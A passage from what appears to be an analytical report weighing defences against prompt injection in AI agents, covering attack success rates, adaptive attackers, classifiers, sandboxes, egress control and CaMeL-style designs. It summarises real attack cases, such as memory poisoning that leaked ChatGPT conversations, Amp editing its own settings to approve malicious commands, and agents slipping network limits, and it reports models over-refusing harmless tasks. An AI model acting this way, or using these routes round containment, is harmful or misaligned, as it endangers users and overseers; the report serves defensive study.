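The best use of the money therefore depended on the surface. In the browser, adding auto mode to the older model helped more than switching to the new one. In computer use, the probes helped little, and 8 of the 14 scenarios still broke with them running. Part of the browser's advantage may come from auto mode's second classifier, which checks actions and which the other two tests did not include.

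The 92% figures probably overstate what better training achieved. Anthropic explains that the attacker in the coding test had learned on an earlier set of models, which gives a new model an advantage unrelated to its training. More capable models are also not always more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 5 in several areas, and in 0.93% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

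The loss equation multiplies failure rates, and the coding results suggest that failure rates combine similarly inside the model layer. Probes removed 70% of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 and 68% against the much more resistant Opus 5, but the absolute reduction fell from 4.9 successful attacks per hundred attempts to 0.4. A safeguard that costs the same to run on both models is therefore worth about a thirteenth as much on Opus 5.

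### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5%, but the measured rate was 5–6%.

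Rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1%, and it gives 5.4% after 100 attempts. The gap could also arise because a few scenarios are easy to attack and the rest are nearly impossible. For example, suppose 1% of all attempts succeed. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at each scenario will break into 63% of them if every scenario has the same 1% weakness, but only 1% of them if attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest.

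Other results show that clustering does happen. In the July computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The other 13 each withstood 200 attempts. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, attackers would have broken about nine scenarios.

A low average is therefore little comfort to a developer whose product resembles the weak scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, 14 times the average. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. But because every success in the test came from that one scenario, repairing it would have removed them all, which would help much more than a small improvement everywhere.

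The attack success rate per attempt is useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who sends one poisoned email to a thousand inboxes, while the rate per scenario is useful when an attacker keeps returning to a single target. However, the rate per scenario depends on how many attempts the test allowed.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set consists of known attacks. A developer can train its model on similar ones, and the score will improve whether or not the model has become better at resisting new kinds of attack.

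Nasr and colleagues showed the size of this problem in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

A classifier aimed at one known attack can look especially strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking it was valuable because the technique had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

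Fixed benchmarks also become easier over time. Anthropic retired one Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near the best possible score. The replacement had 28 scenarios in July, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the success rate against the same model was 4.8%. Some of the rise may be because the September runs included fallbacks to an older model.

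The browser test has a similar weakness. In September, Anthropic tested the newer models with attacks that its testers had developed against Opus 4.7. The zeros for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 therefore show resistance to attacks designed for an older model, and an attacker who studied the newer models might do better.

The clearest evidence comes from two versions of the coding attacker. In September, the original version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a second version for longer and on more varied attacks, and tested it on the same 40 scenarios. This stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in each scenario. An older fallback model answered some of the requests, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

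Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. The tool had trained on the same scenarios it attacked, and it had 200 attempts at each. An outsider usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated failures increase the chance of detection. The 91% figure is therefore too high for everyday attacks. A developer planning for skilled attackers with time to prepare still should not use 2.68% in the loss equation, because it underestimates how often they would succeed.

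Safeguards still helped against the stronger attacker. Probes reduced its success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% against Opus 5 and from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1. They helped Sonnet 5 much less, reducing the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%. Even with probes running, the attacker broke all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 at least once. The probes therefore made a single attempt against Opus 5 80% less likely to succeed, but gave no measurable protection against someone who could make 200 attempts, unless the failed attempts exposed the attacker.

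### Computing costs

Suppose a screening model reads everything the agent reads and costs a tenth as much per token as the main model (an invented figure). Anthropic charges $8 for each million tokens (pieces of words) that Fable 5.2 reads, so screening would add $0.80 per million. Because this cost grows with use and training is mostly a fixed cost, a busy service may prefer to spend on training, while a small one may find screening cheaper.

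A developer can also use more computing power to let the model reason for longer before it acts. The results have been mixed. Extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but in the browser the rate was higher with extended thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). On the older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts also succeeded against Opus 4.6 more often with extended thinking (21.7%) than without it (14.8%). Anthropic could not explain that result and did not see it in its other tests of the model.

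### False refusals and lost performance

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate requests.

The July card shows a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing legitimate ones. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as analysing the results of a security test, and ran each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, compared with 89.4% for Opus 4.8, but completed only 91.6% of the legitimate ones, compared with 99.8%. In September, after Anthropic updated the evaluation, Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of malicious requests and completed 96.9% of legitimate ones, so the true trade-off may be less severe.

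Misuse classifiers have a similar drawback. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic had set them cautiously to release the model sooner, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions, so the false alarm rate must be lower.

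Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards around it, so comparing the two directly measures the performance lost to those safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, by 5.1 percentage points, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. This figure measures the effect of safeguards against misuse, not the effect of prompt-injection probes.

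A developer can regain some usefulness by accepting a little more risk. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in real traffic became 15 times rarer and the checks ran faster. With the new safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 3 of the 389 test scenarios, up from 1 with the old ones. They also succeeded in two more scenarios each against Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Such small differences could be chance, but even if they are real, the update was probably worthwhile, since users are more likely to leave a safeguard on if it seldom interrupts them.

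### Diminishing returns from screening more

A developer with a detector must decide how much to screen. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in teams of AI agents that pass messages to one another. Its main example was a customer-service team that ran on small open models and had five roles, including a database agent and a supervisor. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible but false information, then checked whether the team reached the wrong decision.

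On average, the most dangerous fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. To find such channels in advance, the researchers combined each channel's position in the network with a test on harmless tasks, in which they removed the channel or blanked out its messages and measured how much the team's accuracy fell.

They then added a detector that compared each message with the receiving agent's other evidence and replaced flagged messages with a neutral placeholder.

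| Channels screened | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, ranked most dangerous | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Screening the remaining 80% of channels prevented only 1.8 percentage points more attacks and lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 points. If one task in a hundred carries an attack that would otherwise succeed, extending the screening from the ranked fifth to every channel would make about 130 harmless tasks fail for each additional attack it stopped. Choosing the ranked fifth over a random fifth makes about 22 fail for each additional attack stopped. A company might accept 22 failed refund requests to prevent one serious fraud, but 130 would be harder to justify.

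Even with every channel screened, about two thirds of the attacks got through. This is a floor of the kind described earlier, and wider coverage cannot lower it, so a developer in this position should spend its next dollar on a better detector. The exact numbers may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of work. The researchers found that attacks did less damage, and that it mattered less which channels were screened, where several agents held the same information and could correct one another.

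Selective screening also works less well when attackers know which channels it covers. In another test, Li and colleagues protected two channels and let the attacker corrupt three. An attacker who knew the ranking but not which channels were protected succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 58.3% for one who knew both. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the four most dangerous before each run lowered the better-informed attacker's success rate to 47.8%, but raised the other attacker's to 12.8%.

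## What spending on containment buys

Some attacks will mislead even a well-trained model with good classifiers. Containment limits what the attacker gains when that happens. Each kind of containment guarantees something different and depends on different parts of the system.

### Isolation and file limits

Isolation means running the agent's code in a closed-off part of a computer. A container uses features of the host's operating system to limit the programs inside it to the files, processes and network connections the developer has assigned. These programs still share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let them out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Even an agent that takes complete control of the virtual machine can't reach the host unless there is a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and separates them from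 the host.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested what a sandbox achieves. They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, and on three similar agents. Five targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's program files and stored credentials. All five worked against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. One worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw, and none against Nanobot. The researchers ran all four agents on the same model, so a difference in models can't explain the gap. The sandbox may not explain all of it either, because the agents differ in other ways.

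The sandboxed agents did much worse against the other 11 attacks. Six worked against IronClaw, seven against Nanobot and ten against NemoClaw. In all four agents, one user could extract another user's data, because nothing separated their sessions.

File limits determine which folders the agent can open and whether it can change or delete their contents. They protect everything outside those folders, but a misled agent can still ruin a folder it has permission to edit. The limits rely on the software that checks each file path. A shared folder can contain a link to another part of the disk, so Anthropic advises developers to work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may access that location.

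### Egress control and credentials

Egress control routes the agent's outgoing traffic through a gateway that blocks any address not on an approved list. This guarantees that the agent can't send data directly to an unlisted address. The developer has to trust the gateway and every service on the list, since an approved service might pass the data on.

The gateway must also cover every channel. Of the four agents, only NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web pages, but Pirch and colleagues could use all four to message strangers.

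A fixed list of addresses can't filter requests by their contents. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, point out that fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but the requested address can include confidential text. The list has to allow both the harmless request and the one containing confidential text, or block both.

An agent has to use the user's accounts even when the credentials stay outside the sandbox, so a trusted program holds the passwords and gives the agent more limited access. Claude Cowork leaves credentials in the host computer's password store and gives its virtual machine a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own login. Until the session ends or the token is revoked, a misled agent can misuse whatever the token allows.

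### Least privilege and information flow

Least privilege applies the same idea to every permission. An agent that fills in spreadsheets, for example, doesn't need to read email. If the permissions match the task, an attacker who takes over the agent can use only the access the task needs. This protection holds only if whoever set the permissions judged those needs correctly.

Permissions control whether an agent can open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Information-flow control adds labels that follow the data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read anything the agent derives from both. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. A policy can then forbid the agent from installing software if an untrusted web page might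 have influenced the decision to install it.

The developer must trust the labels and the software that tracks them. A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs affected a given output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Restrictive labels therefore gradually spread to nearly everything, which researchers call label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread in teams of agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to such data. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer messages passed through agents that didn't need them. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator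 raised the share by about five percentage points over the best possible arrangement. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the spread.

Even the best arrangement didn't stop the spread. Someone therefore has to decide when it is safe to remove a label, and the system also depends on that decision being right. The simulation counted exposed tool calls, not failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much work was lost.

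### The case for treating the model as untrusted

An operating system's kernel has to handle any request safely, including one from a hostile program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as a kernel treats a program. A component outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every action against a written policy before it takes effect. A better model makes harmful requests rarer, but the system's security shouldn't depend on having one.

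The paper's case against relying on the model is partly historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist manipulated pictures, and attackers repeatedly got past their defences. Language models have followed the same pattern so far. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report with many of the same authors, adds that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves 1% for attackers to find. Written rules can be wrong too, but people can read them, check them against a specification and explain each decision. As long as enforcement stays correct, tightening a rule also never permits something the old rule blocked, whereas retraining a model might permit something it used to refuse.

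As evidence, the paper analyses eleven published attacks on agents from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. All eleven violated secure information flow. According to the paper's summary, six also exploited excessive permissions, three got past incomplete checks, two tampered with a trusted part of the system, and two exploited human weak links. The paper's descriptions of individual attacks include a few violations missing from these counts.

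Simple rules would have stopped some of these attacks. In one, a malicious document or web page planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it. In another, the coding agent Amp edited its own settings to approve malicious commands. A read-only settings file would have prevented this.

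Other attacks are harder to prevent. One led OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in and paste them into the attacker's page. Moving information between websites is a large part of a browser agent's job, so a rule against it would also block ordinary work. The paper rejects asking the user to confirm every page visit and describes a suitable automatic control as an open problem. The eleven cases therefore show which principles failed, but not how many attacks a developer could have stopped with rules written in advance, or how much ordinary work those rules would have blocked.

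Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that rules for open-ended tasks are hard to write. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and blocks everything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text that an attacker could have written. Starting afresh would be safe but would erase the agent's memory of the work so far.

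Some rules are also hard to define exactly. In "Do not share sensitive data", what counts as sensitive changes with the context. A language model could translate such a rule into a precise policy, but the containment would enforce a mistranslation as strictly as a correct policy. Money spent on containment therefore goes further for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job than for a general assistant, because the developer can write the narrow agent's policy once and test it thoroughly.

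### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains its three main agent products. The chatbot claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, so a misled model can do little damage there. But the model also can't work on the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

Claude Code has to read the user's files and run commands to be useful. It originally asked permission before every write, command or network connection, because Anthropic assumed a developer could judge each request. After users began approving requests with less care, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent read files, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside those limits.

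Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge a technical command, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user shares. Administrators can restrict those folders further, and the user can make a folder read-only or prevent deletion.

Such limits matter most when the model is unlikely to recognise an attack, as in the phishing exercise, where the user entered the attacker's instructions. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have sent out the credentials.

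The theft through Claude Cowork's approved address worked because the attacker's file supplied a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. On Anthropic's servers, the theft was indistinguishable from a normal upload, so the company added a second check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's token. Anthropic now regards approving an address as giving permission to use every function of the service at that address.

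The hypervisor and other standard components held in all three products. Anthropic built the gateway that failed, and its own code also contained the flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had trusted the folder. This is one company's experience, but it makes sense because well-resourced attackers have been testing the standard components for far longer than AI agents have existed. A developer should therefore buy or reuse its isolation components and spend the money it saves on reviewing the code that connects them. Standard software can still fail in a role it isn't suited to. OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a package service that was meant to fetch software rather than confine agents.

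### CaMeL's guarantee

The controls described so far limit what a misled agent can reach. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, aims to prevent an attacker's text from determining the agent's actions. It keeps the user's request separate from untrusted text. Willison blames prompt injection on mixing the two.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. A planning model reads only this request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program that queries the database, summarises the results and sends the summary to Julie. A second model, which has no tools, reads the database entries and writes the summary. If an applicant has hidden an instruction to email the data to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but the program contains no step that emails a stranger.

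An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). This check matters because an attacker might leave the program's steps unchanged but alter the data passed to one of them. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the interpreter, the policies, the tool descriptions and the user's request, but not on either model's ability to recognise an attack.

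*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping task performance comparable to an undefended agent's, but later measurements are less favourable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models with and without CaMeL in teams where a coordinator delegates work to specialised agents. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks and 97 office, banking and travel tasks adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. They also ran 949 attacks per model in the adapted benchmark, without any of CaMeL's optional data policies. Each cell in the table gives the result without CaMeL, then with it.

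| Model | Industrial tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%; 67.0% | 69.1%; 53.6% | 1.5%; 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%; 82.1% | 86.6%; 73.2% | 0%; 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%; 64.3% | 78.4%; 38.1% | 36.1%; 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%; 55.4% | 76.3%; 42.3% | 24.6%; 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3%; 20.5% | 27.8%; 13.4% | 2.1%; 0% |

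Fable 5's AgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

Most of the other losses occurred because CaMeL cannot revise a plan partway through. Stronger models generally lose less, probably because their plans cover more of what could happen.

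The table also shows that the value of containment depends on the model. If one task in a hundred carries an attack, CaMeL makes GPT-4.1 fail about 110 harmless tasks for each attack it stops. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks, because none succeeded without it.

That zero probably reflects easy attacks. *APPA* (2026), a newer information-flow system, left AgentDojo out of its evaluation because the strongest models already resist the benchmark's standard injections. With APPA's enforcement switched off, attacks on other benchmarks succeeded 30–39.5% of the time. A developer that relied on AgentDojo alone would undervalue containment.

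### Computing costs

Running CaMeL also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested 200 AgentDojo cases. The average task took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. CaMeL was slower largely because it called the model repeatedly to write and run its program. ToolFence approves expected tool calls by fixed rules and sends only the unexpected ones to a model for review. Simpler permission checks can slow an agent even less. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that tasks with Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, took 1.2 times as long as with no defence.

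*SPIDES* (2026) estimates that browser agents cost $0.37–$1.42 per task with its information-flow control and $0.17–$0.66 without it, depending on the model. A company running 100,000 tasks a year would pay roughly $20,000 to $76,000 more with the control. Under the Gordon–Loeb limit, the company could justify spending at most $18,400 a year to protect the hypothetical agent from earlier, which has an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Information-flow control would be too expensive for that agent at 100,000 tasks a year, but could suit a service with fewer tasks and more to lose on each.

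### Extending the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL-protected agents, hid an instruction in the database, and gave the team the request about Julie. The coordinator never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

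The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it on any of the five models. But stopping the 0.5% of attacks that had still succeeded on GPT-4.1 lowered its completion rate on the AgentDojo tasks further, from 38.1% to 24.7%. If one task in every hundred contains an attack, that is more than 2,000 extra failed tasks for each extra attack stopped. Fable 5's completion rate fell by only about one percentage point. The tradeoff would look better against attackers who deliberately target the gap between agents, which the benchmark's standard attacks didn't do.

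Computer use is harder, because the planning model has to write a complete program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model plan for many possible situations in advance. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo. They report that the defended agent kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it had five attempts at each task and any success counted. With a single attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks. Stronger planning models should raise these figures, since the planner affected the results more than the model operating the screen.

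This design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, far fewer than the 29.6 times used by a version that planned again after every step. Attackers couldn't add actions to the plan, but they could influence which branch the agent followed. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing such notices. Additional checks by other models didn't reliably prevent this.

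FLOWSH gives up less usefulness by checking commands after they run. It lets an agent run commands in a sandbox, tracks which files and websites each command actually reads, and holds back any change to the user's files until it has checked the result. If a change breaks the policy, the user can approve or reject it. Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On office tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals but completed 9.7 points fewer tasks.

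They also tested FLOWSH without human approval on 19 attack cases, letting the attacker dictate everything the model produced after the injection. None of the attacks succeeded. This is close to a direct measurement of P(*C* | *M*), the chance that containment fails once an attack has misled the model. But 19 cases give only a rough estimate, since a system that failed 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 19.

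A blocked agent also needs a way to continue. *APPA* reports the effect of removing either of two features that help an agent recover from a refused action. No attacks succeeded in either case, but the agent completed only 35.0% of the tasks in one benchmark without one feature and 56.5% without the other. Part of a containment budget should therefore go towards helping the agent find a permitted route to the same goal.

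### Engineering, lost functions and blind spots

Stronger containment can make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever that machine failed to start. The company then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Claude can now help the user diagnose a fault, and Anthropic judges that the change reduced security only minimally. Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors outside, because some of them had to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now have to decide which connectors to trust.

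CaMeL requires a different kind of engineering. Its planning model must be given the exact format of a tool's reply before the reply arrives, so developers have to document the format for every tool. They do this only once per tool, but for a company with hundreds of internal tools, it may be a large part of the cost.

Some protection goes unused because it doesn't work on every operating system. Nanobot's sandbox runs only on Linux, so its developers leave it off by default to support Windows and Mac users. Pirch and colleagues' figures for Nanobot therefore reflect a protection that many of its users don't have. IronClaw did well partly because it has fewer features, which made four of the 16 attacks impossible to attempt.

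Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for watching it. Many companies install software that monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can't inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, so everything the agent does appears as a single program. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Without live monitoring, a company may take longer to notice a theft, which increases the damage and offsets some of the benefit of isolation.

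### Harm through permitted actions

Like the email agent described earlier, an agent that makes payments can do harm within its permissions. Suppose it pays a company's suppliers, and an attacker sends a convincing invoice with a false account number. The agent has permission to read invoices and make payments, so neither a sandbox nor an approved list of banks would prevent the loss. Information-flow control could block payments to any account number taken from an email, but then the agent couldn't pay a new supplier without help. The company could also cap each payment, which would limit the loss but not prevent it.

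The same applies to information the agent gives its user. CaMeL stops a poisoned document from triggering new actions, but the document can still distort a summary. The user may then make a bad decision based on that summary, even though no system has exceeded its permissions.

Some harm also can't be reversed. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup or revoke a stolen token, but can't take back instructions for making a weapon once a user has them, so trained refusals and classifiers have to block those instructions beforehand.

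## Whether the two layers fail independently

The rule for the split multiplied the model's failure rate by containment's, which is correct only if the two layers fail independently. Otherwise, P(*C* | *M*) in the loss equation differs from containment's failure rate across all attacks. If the attacks that mislead the model also tend to get past containment, multiplying the two rates will underestimate the loss, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

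### What a small correlation does

Let *p* be the probability that an attack gets past the first layer, *q* the probability that it gets past the second, and *ρ* the correlation between the two failures. The correlation is 0 when the layers fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out, the probability that both fail is

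*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If each layer misses 1% of attacks and the layers fail independently, 0.01% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises that to 0.109%, about eleven times as many.

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 98% |
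| 0.1 | 0.109% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the second layer still stops 89% of what the first one misses, so it is well worth having. The correlation does more to reduce the return on improving it. Halving the second layer's failure rate would halve the loss if the layers failed independently, but it cuts the loss by only 31% if the correlation stays at 0.1.

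A modest correlation between the two layers' failures can also mean strong dependence, because the correlation can reach 1 only when both layers have the same failure rate. If the model fails 1% of the time and containment fails 10% of the time, the highest possible correlation is 0.30, and at that value containment fails every time the model does.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

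Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

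If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, although it failed on only 936 of the million tests overall. The Irvine program's low failure rate made it look like an excellent backup, but it would have been no help on any test the Virginia program failed.

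The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. In a questionnaire, the students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

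The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently, and they left open whether the result extends to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming objected anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

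*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Here too, programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half of the expected gain in reliability.

A developer can't easily confirm independence by testing, either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of attacks get past both layers, a developer would have to run about 30,000 attacks without a joint failure, whereas Gray Swan's September benchmark had 1,804 attacks.

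### Attacks that are hard for both layers

Layers can fail together even when nothing connects them, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make the point with two systems for detecting intruders on a network. Let *θ*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *θ*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) be the probabilities that systems A and B miss a particular attack *x*, and let *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> be their averages over all attacks. Assume that for any one attack the two failures are independent. For an attack drawn at random, they usually still aren't:

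P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if each system is strong where the other is weak, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts.

Suppose a first layer misses half of the most sophisticated 10% of attacks and 1% of the rest, or 5.9% of all attacks. The table shows the size of the effect for three hypothetical second layers.

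| Second layer | Misses on its own | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak against the same tenth | 5.9% | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| Weak against a different tenth | 5.9% | 0.35% | 0.11% |
| Misses 10% of every kind of attack | 10% | 0.59% | 0.59% |

The layer that misses 10% of all attacks performs worst on its own, but combined with the first layer, it lets through less than a quarter as many attacks as the layer that shares the first one's weakness. The two layers that perform best individually may therefore work poorly together.

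Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to reduce the overlap. Designers can keep the layers apart, for example by giving them separate hardware, or build them by deliberately different methods. They can also choose each layer for its strength against whatever the other tends to miss, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Keeping the layers apart can at best approach independence, but tailoring can do better than independence. To tailor a layer, though, a developer needs failure rates for each type of attack, which can't be recovered from an average over a mixture of attacks.

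Containment backs up the model against some attacks, such as the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise. It helps much less against the false invoice, which tricks the model into doing something containment permits. The two layers are therefore likely to fail together more often for an agent that pays invoices than for one that only edits code in a sandbox.

### Learned judges and fixed rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of the two layers together. Yang tested five gates on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safe system should block. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the other four were language models that judged each action. In this report's terms, the rules are a form of containment and the judges are learned safeguards.

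| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules missed more actions overall than a second judge did, but they complemented the first judge much better. They stopped about 88% of the harmful actions that the first judge missed, while a second judge stopped about half.

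Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth. It made no difference to the combined system, because every group of three judges already caught the additional actions it flagged. A developer that evaluated the pack only by the rules' separate score would have spent money on it without preventing any losses.

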